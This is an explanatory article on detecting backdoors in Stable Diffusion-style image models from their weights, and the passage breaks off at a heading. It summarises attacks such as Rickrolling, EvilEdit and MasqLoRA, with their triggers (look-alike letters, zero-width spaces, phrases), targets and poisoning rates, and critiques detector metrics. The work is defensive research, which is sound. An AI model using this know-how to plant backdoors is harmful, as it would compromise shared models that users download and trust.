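# Detecting backdoors in diffusion models by inspecting their weights

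## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model, and what can an inspector see?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, sound or video by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Most research on this subject uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released text-to-image diffusion models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a single character, a phrase, a small image patch or a pattern in the starting noise. The model draws what the prompt describes unless the trigger is present, in which case it draws what the attacker chose, called the target.

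Few people train diffusion models from scratch. Most download a checkpoint, a file of trained weights, from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where anyone, including an attacker, can upload files. The hope behind weight inspection is that planting a backdoor leaves a detectable trace in the weights, so that an inspector could find it without having to guess the trigger.

### How the model makes an image

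Training damages real images and has the network estimate the damage. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the damaged image $x_t$ as a weighted sum of two parts. One part is the original image $x_0$, multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The other is random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same dimensions, multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The time step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, often 1,000, and marks the noise level. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is almost the original picture and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network then tries to recover $\epsilon$, and its training loss is

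$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ for the network's prediction of the noise, given the damaged image and the time step. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of squared differences over all values, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images, noise samples and time steps. Training lowers $L$ by adjusting $\theta$ slightly after each batch, in a direction that depends on the gradient of the loss. A published checkpoint therefore contains the starting weights plus the sum of all the adjustments, with no record of the individual adjustments or the images used to compute them.

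To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards from $T$ to 0. One step, following Truong and colleagues, is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t\,\eta, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the noise factor for a single step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$), $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The sampler subtracts a portion $b_t$ of the predicted noise, rescales, adds a little randomness back and repeats. Faster samplers skip many of the steps at some cost in quality, but they call the same network. One set of weights serves every time step, and $t$ is simply one of its inputs.

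### The parts an attacker could alter

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. The text encoder turns a prompt into a list of vectors, the embedding $c$. The image autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array, the latent $z$, and expands it again at the end. The denoising network works on latents instead of pixels and takes the embedding as a third input, so its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ and the loss is otherwise unchanged. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This amplifies the text's effect on the picture, including the effect of any trigger in the prompt.

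The text encoder in the earlier Stable Diffusion models comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match images with their captions. The denoising network receives the prompt only through this encoder, so an attacker can change the meaning of a prompt without altering the rest of the pipeline. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to coarser resolutions and then expands it, using direct links between the two halves to carry detail across. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

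Text reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, give the output of such a layer as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_k c, \quad V = W_v c$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's embedding through two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each position in the image, the layer compares the query with the key of every token in the prompt, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and returns the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. Changing $W_k$ or $W_v$ therefore changes what a word contributes to a picture wherever the word occurs. Zhai and colleagues mapped these proportions for a backdoor that pastes a small image into the corner of every picture, and found that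 the trigger's share was concentrated on that corner.

A diffusion transformer like Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image share the same attention layers, so the U-Net key and value matrices that some detectors are built to inspect have no exact counterpart in it.

Both designs also contain normalisation layers, which bring the numbers passing through the network to a common mean and spread, then multiply them by a scale and add a shift. These layers hold a tiny fraction of the weights, but each scale acts on a whole channel of the signal, so a small edit can have a wide effect. In a diffusion transformer, a small subnetwork typically computes the scale and shift from the time step.

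The last part, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, is optional. It is a small separate file that a user loads on top of a base model to add a style, a character or an object. It leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank is 8, then $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 to 16 as the typical rank. Its benign adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about 11 million parameters, compared with 860 million for the base model. People now share adapters widely, and a popular one on Civitai can get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads.

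### A backdoor in one letter

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) built one of the first backdoors in a text-to-image model by retraining only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The altered model still produced boats on a lake from a prompt about them, but it produced the singer Rick Astley when a Cyrillic о replaced one Latin o in the prompt. The two letters look the same on a screen but have different Unicode numbers, so the text encoder treats them as different symbols. The Cyrillic letter is the trigger and Astley is the target. Planting a single backdoor took under two minutes on one graphics processor.

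A target can be far less conspicuous than a pop singer, such as a change of style, an advertisement, or a speed limit sign where the prompt described a stop sign. Wang and colleagues point out that swapped signs could do real damage if someone trained a traffic-sign recogniser on the pictures without checking them.

Six attacks recur in tests of detectors, and for an inspector the main difference between them is where they change the model.

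- BadDiffusion, from Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, changes the denoising network of a model that takes no text.
- VillanDiffusion, from Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, also changes the denoising network, and its text-to-image version does so through a LoRA adapter.
- Rickrolling changes the text encoder.
- BadT2I, the attack of Zhai and colleagues, changes the U-Net.
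- EvilEdit changes the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, about 2.2% of the parameters.
- MasqLoRA, the attack of Lyu and colleagues, supplies an adapter that changes both the text encoder and the U-Net.

*T2IShield* (2024) sorts attacks on text-to-image models into those that target the text encoder and those that target the U-Net. MasqLoRA, a later attack, targets both. Rickrolling leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged, so a detector that inspects only the U-Net cannot detect it.

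The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. This is simple to count for an image classifier, which outputs a label, but when the output is a picture, somebody has to decide whether the target is there. Struppek and colleagues therefore thought a single rate was a poor fit and relied mainly on similarity measures. In some of their examples, changing one letter left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and several letters had to be changed to remove those traces.

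An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the images. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran nine attacks under the same conditions and scored the images twice, once with a standard image classifier and once with the multimodal model GPT-4o. EvilEdit, set to turn dogs into cats, succeeded 37.1% of the time according to the classifier and 61.1% according to GPT-4o. The EvilEdit paper had reported success rates of up to 100% in its own experiments. An attack with a high success rate can also remove most of the prompt's other content. Rickrolling scored 96.8% with GPT-4o as judge, but only 5.5% of the prompt's other content remained in the triggered images.

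A fair test of a detector also has to take the success rate into account. When Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on poisoned data without their own modifications, the trigger worked only about 5% of the time, so the resulting file barely had a backdoor. A benchmark that labels files by how they were trained, without checking that the trigger works, would count it as an error when a detector classifies such a file as clean.

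### The inspector's position

An inspector is concerned with the situation of an ordinary user. In their BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues describe a user who downloads a checkpoint from a third party, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the quality is as good as promised. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

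This check catches almost nothing, because attackers train the model to behave normally on clean inputs while they train the backdoor. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the clean model had an FID of 12.97 and the backdoored versions ranged from 12.75 to 13.44, so some scored slightly better than the original. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Their corner-patch backdoor still worked after 10,000 steps of such training.

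The user in the VillanDiffusion scenario has some of the clean training data, but the inspector here has none and does not know the trigger. Trying candidate triggers is a poor substitute for knowing it. The triggers in the attacks above include a look-alike letter, an invisible zero-width space and everyday phrases such as "beautiful cat" and "cool car", and nobody can run every such phrase through a model. The inspector's options therefore depend on what they have besides the model file.

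An inspector who has only the suspect weights can compute statistics for each matrix, such as how large its values are overall or how strongly a few directions dominate it, and can compare layers with each other or with other models of the same design. But these statistics mostly reflect the original training, which used far more data than inserting a backdoor does. The file also doesn't record which values changed when the model was last trained.

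A trusted copy of the base model, the original checkpoint from which the suspect descends, improves matters considerably. The inspector can subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

This weight difference contains only the uploader's changes, which may be honest or hostile. Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned by hobbyists, also differs from its base, so the inspector has to ask whether a backdoor changes the weights differently from honest fine-tuning. The subtraction also needs the right base. Chou and colleagues allow for an attacker who trains a model from scratch, in which case no base exists, and an uploader can always name the wrong one.

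Adapters are an exception because the file contains $B$ and $A$ but none of the original matrix. The product of $B$ and $A$ is the weight difference, so the inspector can compute it without a base model. This doesn't work if someone merges the adapter into a full checkpoint before publishing it.

At the highest level of access, the inspector can also run prompts and examine the images, the activations inside the network and the cross-attention maps. This takes computing time and requires executing an untrusted model. The images alone may not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary prompts produce ordinary pictures. The value of running prompts therefore depends on whether a backdoor disturbs the model's internal workings even when the trigger is absent, or on whether the inspector can reconstruct the trigger.

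Backdoor detection can also be done at two levels. Model-level detection checks whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor, and a hub or a user could do it once, before anyone relies on the file. Input-level detection checks whether a particular prompt or starting noise is activating a backdoor, and must be repeated each time the model runs. Inspecting weights can only provide model-level detection, because there is no input to judge. Some methods work at both levels. According to Lin and colleagues, TERD reconstructs a trigger and then uses it to test both models and inputs. The literature does not use these terms consistently. In the same benchmark, "model-level" refers only to defences that remove a backdoor, while the detection of suspect models is classed as "input-level".

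### How to score a detector

A model-level detector usually gives each checkpoint a score and flags those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of backdoored checkpoints that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean checkpoints that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all checkpoints that it classifies correctly.

The detection rate is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, and two recent papers report unrelated figures of 99.8%, one for each. Lyu and colleagues report that their trigger works 99.8% of the time. *STEDiff* (ICLR 2026) reports 99.8% as the highest detection rate of its detector, STEDF. The detector relies partly on "enrichment", the paper's term for the abnormal build-up of gradient updates that planting a backdoor causes.

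Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of files in the test. If a hub has 1,000 clean checkpoints and 10 backdoored ones, a detector that catches 9 backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean files raises 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Its accuracy is about 95%, while a program that labels every file clean would score 99% and detect no backdoors. Many experiments use roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, where the same detector would look excellent. When screening a real hub, where backdoors are presumably rare, the false-positive rate matters at least as much as the detection rate.

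All three measures change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on one. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored checkpoint a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC is good for comparing two statistics of the weights on the same set of models, but an inspector with a single downloaded file still has to choose a threshold. If clean models of another kind, such as heavily fine-tuned ones, tend to score higher than the clean models in the test, a threshold that worked in the test will produce false alarms on them, even if the AUROC was high.

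## What does planting a backdoor do to the weights?

Most attacks plant a backdoor by training the model, so any trace must be in the difference between the weights before and after training. Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights. The argument for inspecting them is that backdoor training repeats one association thousands of times, and the effects add up in a way that those of varied training do not.

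### How small updates add up

Plain gradient descent changes the weights at step $k$ by

$$W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta\, g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch of training samples and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. Over $N$ steps the intermediate values cancel, leaving

$$\Delta W = W_N - W_0 = -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k$$

The weight difference is minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients. In work on backdoors, "gradient accumulation" means this build-up.

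The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. An update on one batch changes the weights and therefore the gradients of all later batches (*Task Vector Descent*, 2026). The correction depends on the curvature of the loss and is small when the learning rate is small. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weight difference after one step on the whole data set is exactly $-\eta$ times the gradient at the base model, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments on seven image benchmarks, the gradients from the first five epochs, or passes through the data, had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first, where 1 means the same direction. Fine-tuning can therefore keep moving the weights in much the same direction for some time.

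An attacker usually mixes clean samples with a share $p$ of poisoned ones, typically 5% to 10% according to Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Gungnir*. The average gradient is then

$$g_k = (1-p)\,g_k^{\text{clean}} + p\,g_k^{\text{trigger}}$$

The base model's training has already brought the average gradient on ordinary data close to zero. Individual batches still produce gradients, but these point in different directions and largely cancel over time. The poisoned samples all pair the same trigger with the same target, so at first the model gets them wrong in the same way and their gradients point in similar directions.

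Suppose a tenth of the samples carry the trigger and each contributes a gradient of 1, always with the same sign, to one weight. Together they add a drift of 0.1 per step, while the clean samples add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise is ten times larger than the drift in a single step, but the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps both equal 10, and after 10,000 steps the drift has reached 1,000 and the noise only 100. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the backdoor has then moved the weight by 0.01 and the noise by about 0.001.

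The real ratio will differ from the one in the example. Noise builds up more slowly, because the clean gradient starts to pull a weight back once noise has moved it away from its optimum. The drift also weakens as the model learns the trigger and makes smaller errors on it. The clean samples may also cause some drift, since the fine-tuning images rarely match the base model's original data.

Measurements on image classifiers partly support this picture. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, recorded the gradients of clean and poisoned samples separately during training. The poisoned samples had much larger gradients at every poisoning rate tested, especially in the early epochs. The paper argues that their gradients should also point in more similar directions, because they all have the same target class while clean samples have many. However, an earlier version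 of *BackdoorBench* reported that the gradients of poisoned samples became smaller and less consistent as the number of poisoned samples and the strength of the trigger increased. This is probably because the model learns an easy trigger quickly and then has little error left to correct. If so, a very effective backdoor need not leave a very large trace in the weights. A diffusion model has no classes, but a fixed target image plays much the same role. A looser target, such as any cat wherever the prompt mentions a dog, should produce less uniform gradients.

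The drift should also be stronger in some weights than in others. A cross-attention layer computes its keys as $K = W_k c$, so each token contributes $\delta c^{\top}$ to the gradient of $W_k$, where $c$ is the token's embedding and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to its key. If the trigger's embedding is nearly the same in every poisoned prompt, these contributions add up to a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The total change then acts mainly on the trigger and on words with similar embeddings.

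*Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), which deals with language models, expresses the same idea as a ratio for each weight $w_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\left[g_i^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[g_i^2\right]}$$

The paper assumes that this ratio is far above 1 for "poisonous" weights and far below 1 for all others. This simplifies the mathematics, but a weight that is used for both the trigger and ordinary prompts would have a ratio somewhere in between.

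### What the Adam optimiser changes

Most large-scale training uses Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). It keeps a running average $m_k$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $v_k$, of their squares, and updates the weight by

$$W_{k+1} = W_k - \eta\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the gradients of a weight become 1,000 times larger, the top and the bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba show that, except when gradients are very sparse, no step is much larger than $\eta$.

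Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, rewrote the step for the case in which both averages reach equally far back:

$$\Delta W_k = -\eta\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(m_k)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_k^2/m_k^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ estimates the variance of the gradients. A weight whose gradients are consistent from step to step moves by almost the full $\eta$ each time, however small those gradients are, while a weight with noisy gradients moves by much less.

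In the example above, with a drift of 0.1 and noise of 1, Adam moves the weight by about $0.1\eta$ per step on average. After 10,000 steps the drift comes to about $1{,}000\eta$ and the noise to about $100\eta$, the same ratio as before. The choice of optimizer matters when an inspector compares weights with each other. If a second weight has a constant gradient of 0.0001 and no noise, plain gradient descent moves it by $\eta$ in total, a thousandth as far as the first weight, while Adam moves it by $10{,}000\eta$, ten times as far as the first weight.

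A large entry in the weight difference is therefore a sign that the gradients were consistent, though they may have been small. This could help an inspector, because a backdoor can move a weight a long way even with small gradients. It also means that the larger gradients of poisoned samples in BackdoorBench would be less visible in a model trained with Adam. Zhou and colleagues note that their results do not apply exactly to Adam, but they consider it close enough to gradient descent for the intuition to hold.

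AdamW, a common variant of Adam, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the gradients. With a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 1%. A weight of 1 therefore loses about 0.01, as much as the backdoor contributed in the first example. The scales in normalisation layers often start near 1, so the effect on them can be large unless the training set-up exempts them from decay.

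### Which gradients an inspector can see

The gradients that planted a backdoor existed only during training, on the attacker's computer. Subtracting the base model's weights from the backdoored model's recovers only the sum of those gradients, or a rescaled sum with Adam, and many different sequences of gradients give the same sum. For example, a weight that rose by 5 and then fell by 5 ends where it began. *STEDiff* describes enrichment as abnormal gradient accumulation, but an inspector can only look for the result in the weights and cannot observe the accumulation itself.

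An inspector can also run the finished model on chosen inputs, called probes, and compute new gradients. Several defences do this, and their names make them easy to confuse with weight inspection. The new gradients show how the loss would respond to a further change, rather than what training has already changed, which is what the weight difference shows. The most revealing probes would contain the trigger, which the inspector does not have.

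*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), for example, separates poisoned from clean samples by the directions of their gradients inside a classifier. This requires a data set that contains some poisoned samples, but someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has only the checkpoint. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) needs only a language model and some clean test data, without a trusted base model or knowledge of the trigger. It scores gradients and attention on each input. Newly computed gradients can also be hard to interpret. In *Poison as a Cure* (2019), the gradients with respect to an image's pixels were too noisy to reveal the poison directly, even on poisoned images, so the method had to filter them first.

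### Measurements of a planted backdoor

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, measured the weight difference in backdoored Stable Diffusion models. The 2026 revision of their paper defines the change in a tensor, meaning one array of weights such as a single key matrix, as

$$d = \frac{|\Delta w_1| + |\Delta w_2| + \cdots + |\Delta w_n|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of weights in the tensor and $\Delta w_1$ to $\Delta w_n$ are their entries in the weight difference. This is the average distance that the weights in the tensor moved, ignoring direction. In the infected U-Nets, the normalisation layers changed most. Next came the ResNet layers, which process the image with convolutions, and then the transformer blocks, which contain the attention layers. Wu and colleagues suspect that this order matters for how the backdoor works.

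Two effects that don't require a backdoor could explain part of this change. A normalisation scale multiplies a whole channel, so every position in the image contributes to its gradient, and a target that fills the picture can make many of those contributions have the same sign. Weight decay could also add to the change if it was active during training.

The paper also shows that a backdoor can be planted by changing few weights. Wu and colleagues trained only part of the U-Net's upsampling half, which expands the image back to full resolution, and froze the rest of the model. This changed 18 million of the pipeline's 1,066 million parameters, or 1.7%. By their count, BadT2I changes 859 million and Rickrolling 123 million. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor still produced its target 99.95% of the time, and the FID on clean prompts rose only from 17.98 to 18.78. Training more blocks did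 not reliably strengthen the backdoor, and training too many sometimes weakened it.

The attackers in this experiment chose where to concentrate the changes. The result therefore shows that a backdoor can fit into a small part of the network, but not that an attack on the whole U-Net would concentrate its changes in the same part. The evidence for that second claim is the ranking of layers, which is much less striking than the 1.7% figure.

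Wu and colleagues trained the normalisation layers, ResNet layers and transformer blocks separately and in combination, but their paper is inconsistent about which of them a backdoor needs. According to the main text, normalisation layers and transformer blocks together are enough, with some loss of image quality, and the ResNet layers only help to preserve that quality. The caption of the results figure gives ResNet layers and transformer blocks as the minimum. In both accounts, no component is sufficient alone and the transformer blocks are necessary. The transformer blocks changed least of the three, so a detector that looked only for the largest changes could miss weights that the backdoor depends on.

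Wu and colleagues also compared their backdoor with attacks that train the whole U-Net. Their backdoor produced a much smaller average weight change and a much smaller Euclidean distance from the base model (the square root of the sum of all squared changes). They conclude that defences based on parameters would find it harder to detect. That is plausible for a detector that relies on a single overall average, since the frozen weights lower that average. An inspector with the correct base model can do better by listing the tensors that changed. The frozen ones should show a difference of exactly zero, unless someone has converted the file to another numerical precision. The list would show which tensors the uploader trained, but not the purpose of the training.

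### Enrichment and the role of time steps

*STEDiff* proposes a more general account. It observes that enrichment affects only part of the network, and that a small subset of time steps contributes most to planting the backdoor. The paper calls these spatial and temporal redundancy, because ordinary backdoor training includes weights and time steps that it could leave out.

As evidence, the paper presents an attack that exploits both kinds of redundancy. It plants backdoors up to 15.07 times faster than earlier methods and uses 82% less graphics memory. Like the BadBlocks experiment, the attack shows what is enough to plant a backdoor, in this case a small part of the network and a few time steps. That makes it reasonable to look for the trace there, although an attack without these limits could still spread its changes more widely.

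The time-step observation has a precedent in Gungnir, an attack in which Zhang and colleagues used the style of an input image as the trigger. When they trained the backdoor at every time step, the model produced the target whatever the input. They attribute this to the noisiest steps, where the input is almost pure noise and the model can respond to the noise as if it were the trigger. Training the backdoor on only a short range of time steps solved the problem. Gungnir is an unusual attack with its own loss function, so this result does not establish that the same range matters for a word trigger. It is also not independent support, since Yu Pan co-wrote Gungnir, BadBlocks and *STEDiff*.

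*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) reports a related effect in trained models. It compares the noise that a model predicts at neighbouring time steps. The difference between the two predictions stays stable on benign inputs but jumps at certain steps when a trigger is active. A backdoor can evidently act much more strongly at some noise levels than at others, although this does not show which levels mattered during training.

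The weight difference cannot reveal that either. Grouping the gradients by time step gives

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of all the gradient contributions from samples at noise level $t$. The same weights serve every time step, so a checkpoint contains only the total. A backdoor trained at 50 noise levels and one trained at 1,000 could leave the same total. Enrichment is something an inspector can look for in a file, while differences between time steps become visible only when the network runs. The STEDF detector uses both.

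### Honest fine-tuning also concentrates its changes

The derivation above applies to any training that repeats one association, whatever its purpose. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) teaches Stable Diffusion to draw a user's own dog from as few as four photographs. The method, Custom Diffusion, attaches the dog to a made-up word, which starts as a copy of a rarely used token. It also trains on 200 ordinary images so that the model does not forget what other dogs look like. An attacker who links a rare trigger to a target, and adds clean data to keep the model's normal behaviour, does nearly the same thing, the main difference being that the user of Custom Diffusion knows about the special word.

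Backdoors and personalisation may still differ in degree, though a long fine-tune on one subject could leave a stronger trace than a backdoor that the model learned quickly. Teaching a model to draw a particular dog requires relatively little correction because the output is still a dog, whereas a backdoor may have to replace a boat on a lake with a singer. The backdoor should produce larger errors and larger gradients at first. But Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradients, so the change in the weights depends mainly on how consistent the gradients are and on the number of steps.

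Several groups have measured where honest fine-tuning changes the weights, usually to decide which layers were worth training. Kumari and colleagues computed the relative change of each layer,

$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert\theta'_l-\theta_l\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

where $\theta_l$ and $\theta'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after training. After they had trained the whole U-Net on photographs of moongates, a kind of circular garden gate, the cross-attention layers had changed much more than the rest, although they held only 5% of the parameters. Other subjects gave similar results.

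In *Encoder-based Domain Tuning for Fast Personalization of Text-to-Image Models*, Gal, Bermano and colleagues (2023) examined 50 fully tuned models from a public Hugging Face library of objects and artistic styles. These are closer to the models an inspector would find on a real hub. They divided the average change in each layer by the average value of its weights. Cross-attention layers scored 59.2, self-attention layers 47.4 and all other layers 10.5. The upsampling blocks scored 24.1 and the downsampling blocks 15.6, so benign models also changed most in the half of the U-Net where Wu and colleagues placed their backdoor.

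The results differ at a finer level. Within cross-attention, Gal and colleagues found that the query matrices changed most. *Separate-and-Enhance* (2023), which trained a model to combine several objects correctly, found the largest change in the key matrices and the smallest in the value matrices. *Textual Localization* (2024) fine-tuned the cross-attention layers on six single concepts and found that the value matrices changed most. *Upcycling Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Multi-Task Capabilities* (Chavhan, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL to editing, sharpening and filling in pictures. It found that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention, moved furthest. But it measured total distance without dividing by the size of the layer, which favours large matrices, and feed-forward matrices are usually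 larger than attention matrices. The differences between studies probably reflect the task as well as the measure. An inspector therefore has no single pattern of honest fine-tuning to compare with a suspect file.

Honest developers also restrict their changes on purpose. Custom Diffusion trains only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, about 3% of the model's weights, to save time and storage. EvilEdit plants its backdoor in the same matrices. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains adapters on just three cross-attention layers of SDXL to improve the text in its images. Training all the cross-attention layers instead made the model collapse. Honest changes can also be concentrated within a layer. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the weight differences of honestly fine-tuned models as intrinsically low-rank in each layer,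 which means that a few directions account for most of the change. An inspector who treated any large change to a small part of the weights as a backdoor would therefore flag many honest models.

Wu and colleagues measured absolute changes in the weights and found the largest in normalisation layers, while Kumari's and Gal's groups measured relative changes and found the largest in attention layers. Because the measures differ, both rankings could come from the same model. Suppose a normalisation scale moves from 1 to 1.01 and an attention weight moves from 0.02 to 0.022. The normalisation scale has changed five times as much in absolute terms, but the attention weight has changed ten times as much in relative terms. Kumari's and Gal's groups also averaged the normalisation layers together with the much larger convolutional layers, which could hide a change in the normalisation layers.

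A fair test would be to train the same layers of the same base model, with the same optimiser and number of steps, once on poisoned data and once on a single benign subject. A difference that still appeared under these conditions would be much better evidence of a backdoor than concentration alone.

Time steps might help distinguish a backdoored model from one personalised on an ordinary subject. Gal and colleagues tuned their personalised models on one image for only 5 to 15 steps and found that batches of at least 16 were crucial. Each copy of the image in a batch receives a different amount of noise, so a large batch trains the model on the subject at many noise levels. If a backdoor needs only a few levels and an ordinary subject needs many, the two kinds of model might respond differently across time steps even when their weight differences look alike.

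## How does the STEDF detector work, and how reliable are its scores?

STEDF looks for changes concentrated in part of the weights and for uneven behaviour across time steps. *STEDiff* presents it together with a fast attack called STEBA. The paper reports a detection rate of up to 99.8% for STEDF, and a later comparison by another group found accuracies from 83.3% to 99.3%. Some or all of these figures may measure how well STEDF recognises triggered prompts rather than how well it recognises a backdoored file.

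### The detector's two features

The abstract of *STEDiff* describes STEDF only as modelling "the enrichment phenomenon in weights and anisotropy across time steps". It does not specify which layers STEDF reads or how it quantifies and combines these two features. It also does not mention a base model, labelled examples of backdoored models or test prompts, any of which such a detector might need.

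The missing details matter because they determine who could use the detector. Take enrichment first. An inspector with the correct base model could compute the weight difference and ask how much of the total change lies in each layer. One simple measure for layer $l$ would be

$$c_l = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_l\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert \Delta W_j\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is the layer's part of the weight difference and the sum runs over all layers. In a network with 100 layers that all changed equally, each layer's share would be 1%. If five layers accounted for half of the total change, their shares would average 10%. This formula is only an illustration, and STEDF may use something quite different. An inspector without the base model could not compute it at all and would have to compare the suspect's weights with those of other models, which means collecting suitable ones first.

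Anisotropy normally means that a property depends on direction, as when wood is stronger along the grain than across it. For time steps, it presumably means that a backdoor affects the model much more at some noise levels than at others. That would fit the paper's observation that only a few time steps matter much in planting a backdoor. These differences appear only when the network runs, so STEDF probably doesn't rely on inspecting weights alone.

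*Backdoor Sentinel*, whose signal is a jump between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps, gives an idea of what a measurement across time steps can look like. It computes the gap

$$d_t = \mathrm{MSE}(\epsilon_t,\,\epsilon_{t+1})$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference over all the values in the two predictions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, measured the same gap on 1,000 benign prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It followed a regular curve over the course of generation, and the curves for individual prompts closely resembled the average. However, benign images also changed a lot from step to step late in the process. A large gap at a late step can therefore be normal, so a detector must compare each gap with the usual value for that step.

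The same group then compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger for each attack. The trigger altered the model's internal behaviour every time, but the difference peaked at different steps for different attacks. A detector designed around the pattern of one attack could therefore miss another.

How STEDF combines its features matters just as much. A weighted sum with a threshold would need some clean models or prompts to set the threshold. A trained classifier would also need labelled examples of backdoors, and it could do very well on the attacks in its training set but badly on a new one, so a fair test would have to use attacks outside that set.

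### What "up to 99.8%" can mean

The abstract of *STEDiff* gives a 99.8% detection rate but no false-positive rate. A detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The abstract also doesn't name the attacks tested or give the number of models or prompts.

The words "up to" mean that 99.8% was the best of several results, and the others could have been much lower. For example, Li and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also be described as "up to 99.3%", although one of them was 89.3%.

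Unless the 99.8% rate is an average of several results, the test must have had at least 400 backdoored or triggered cases. One miss in 400 gives 99.75%, which rounds to 99.8%. With fewer cases, even one miss would bring the rate below 99.75%, and no misses would give 100%.

The 99.8% is fairly likely to be a share of prompts rather than of models, although this can't be proved from the arithmetic. If each case was a separate model, someone had to plant hundreds of backdoors to get a single result. That is possible, since EvilEdit takes only about a second per model and STEBA is also fast, but it is much easier to run hundreds of triggered prompts through one backdoored model.

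### The comparison by Li and colleagues

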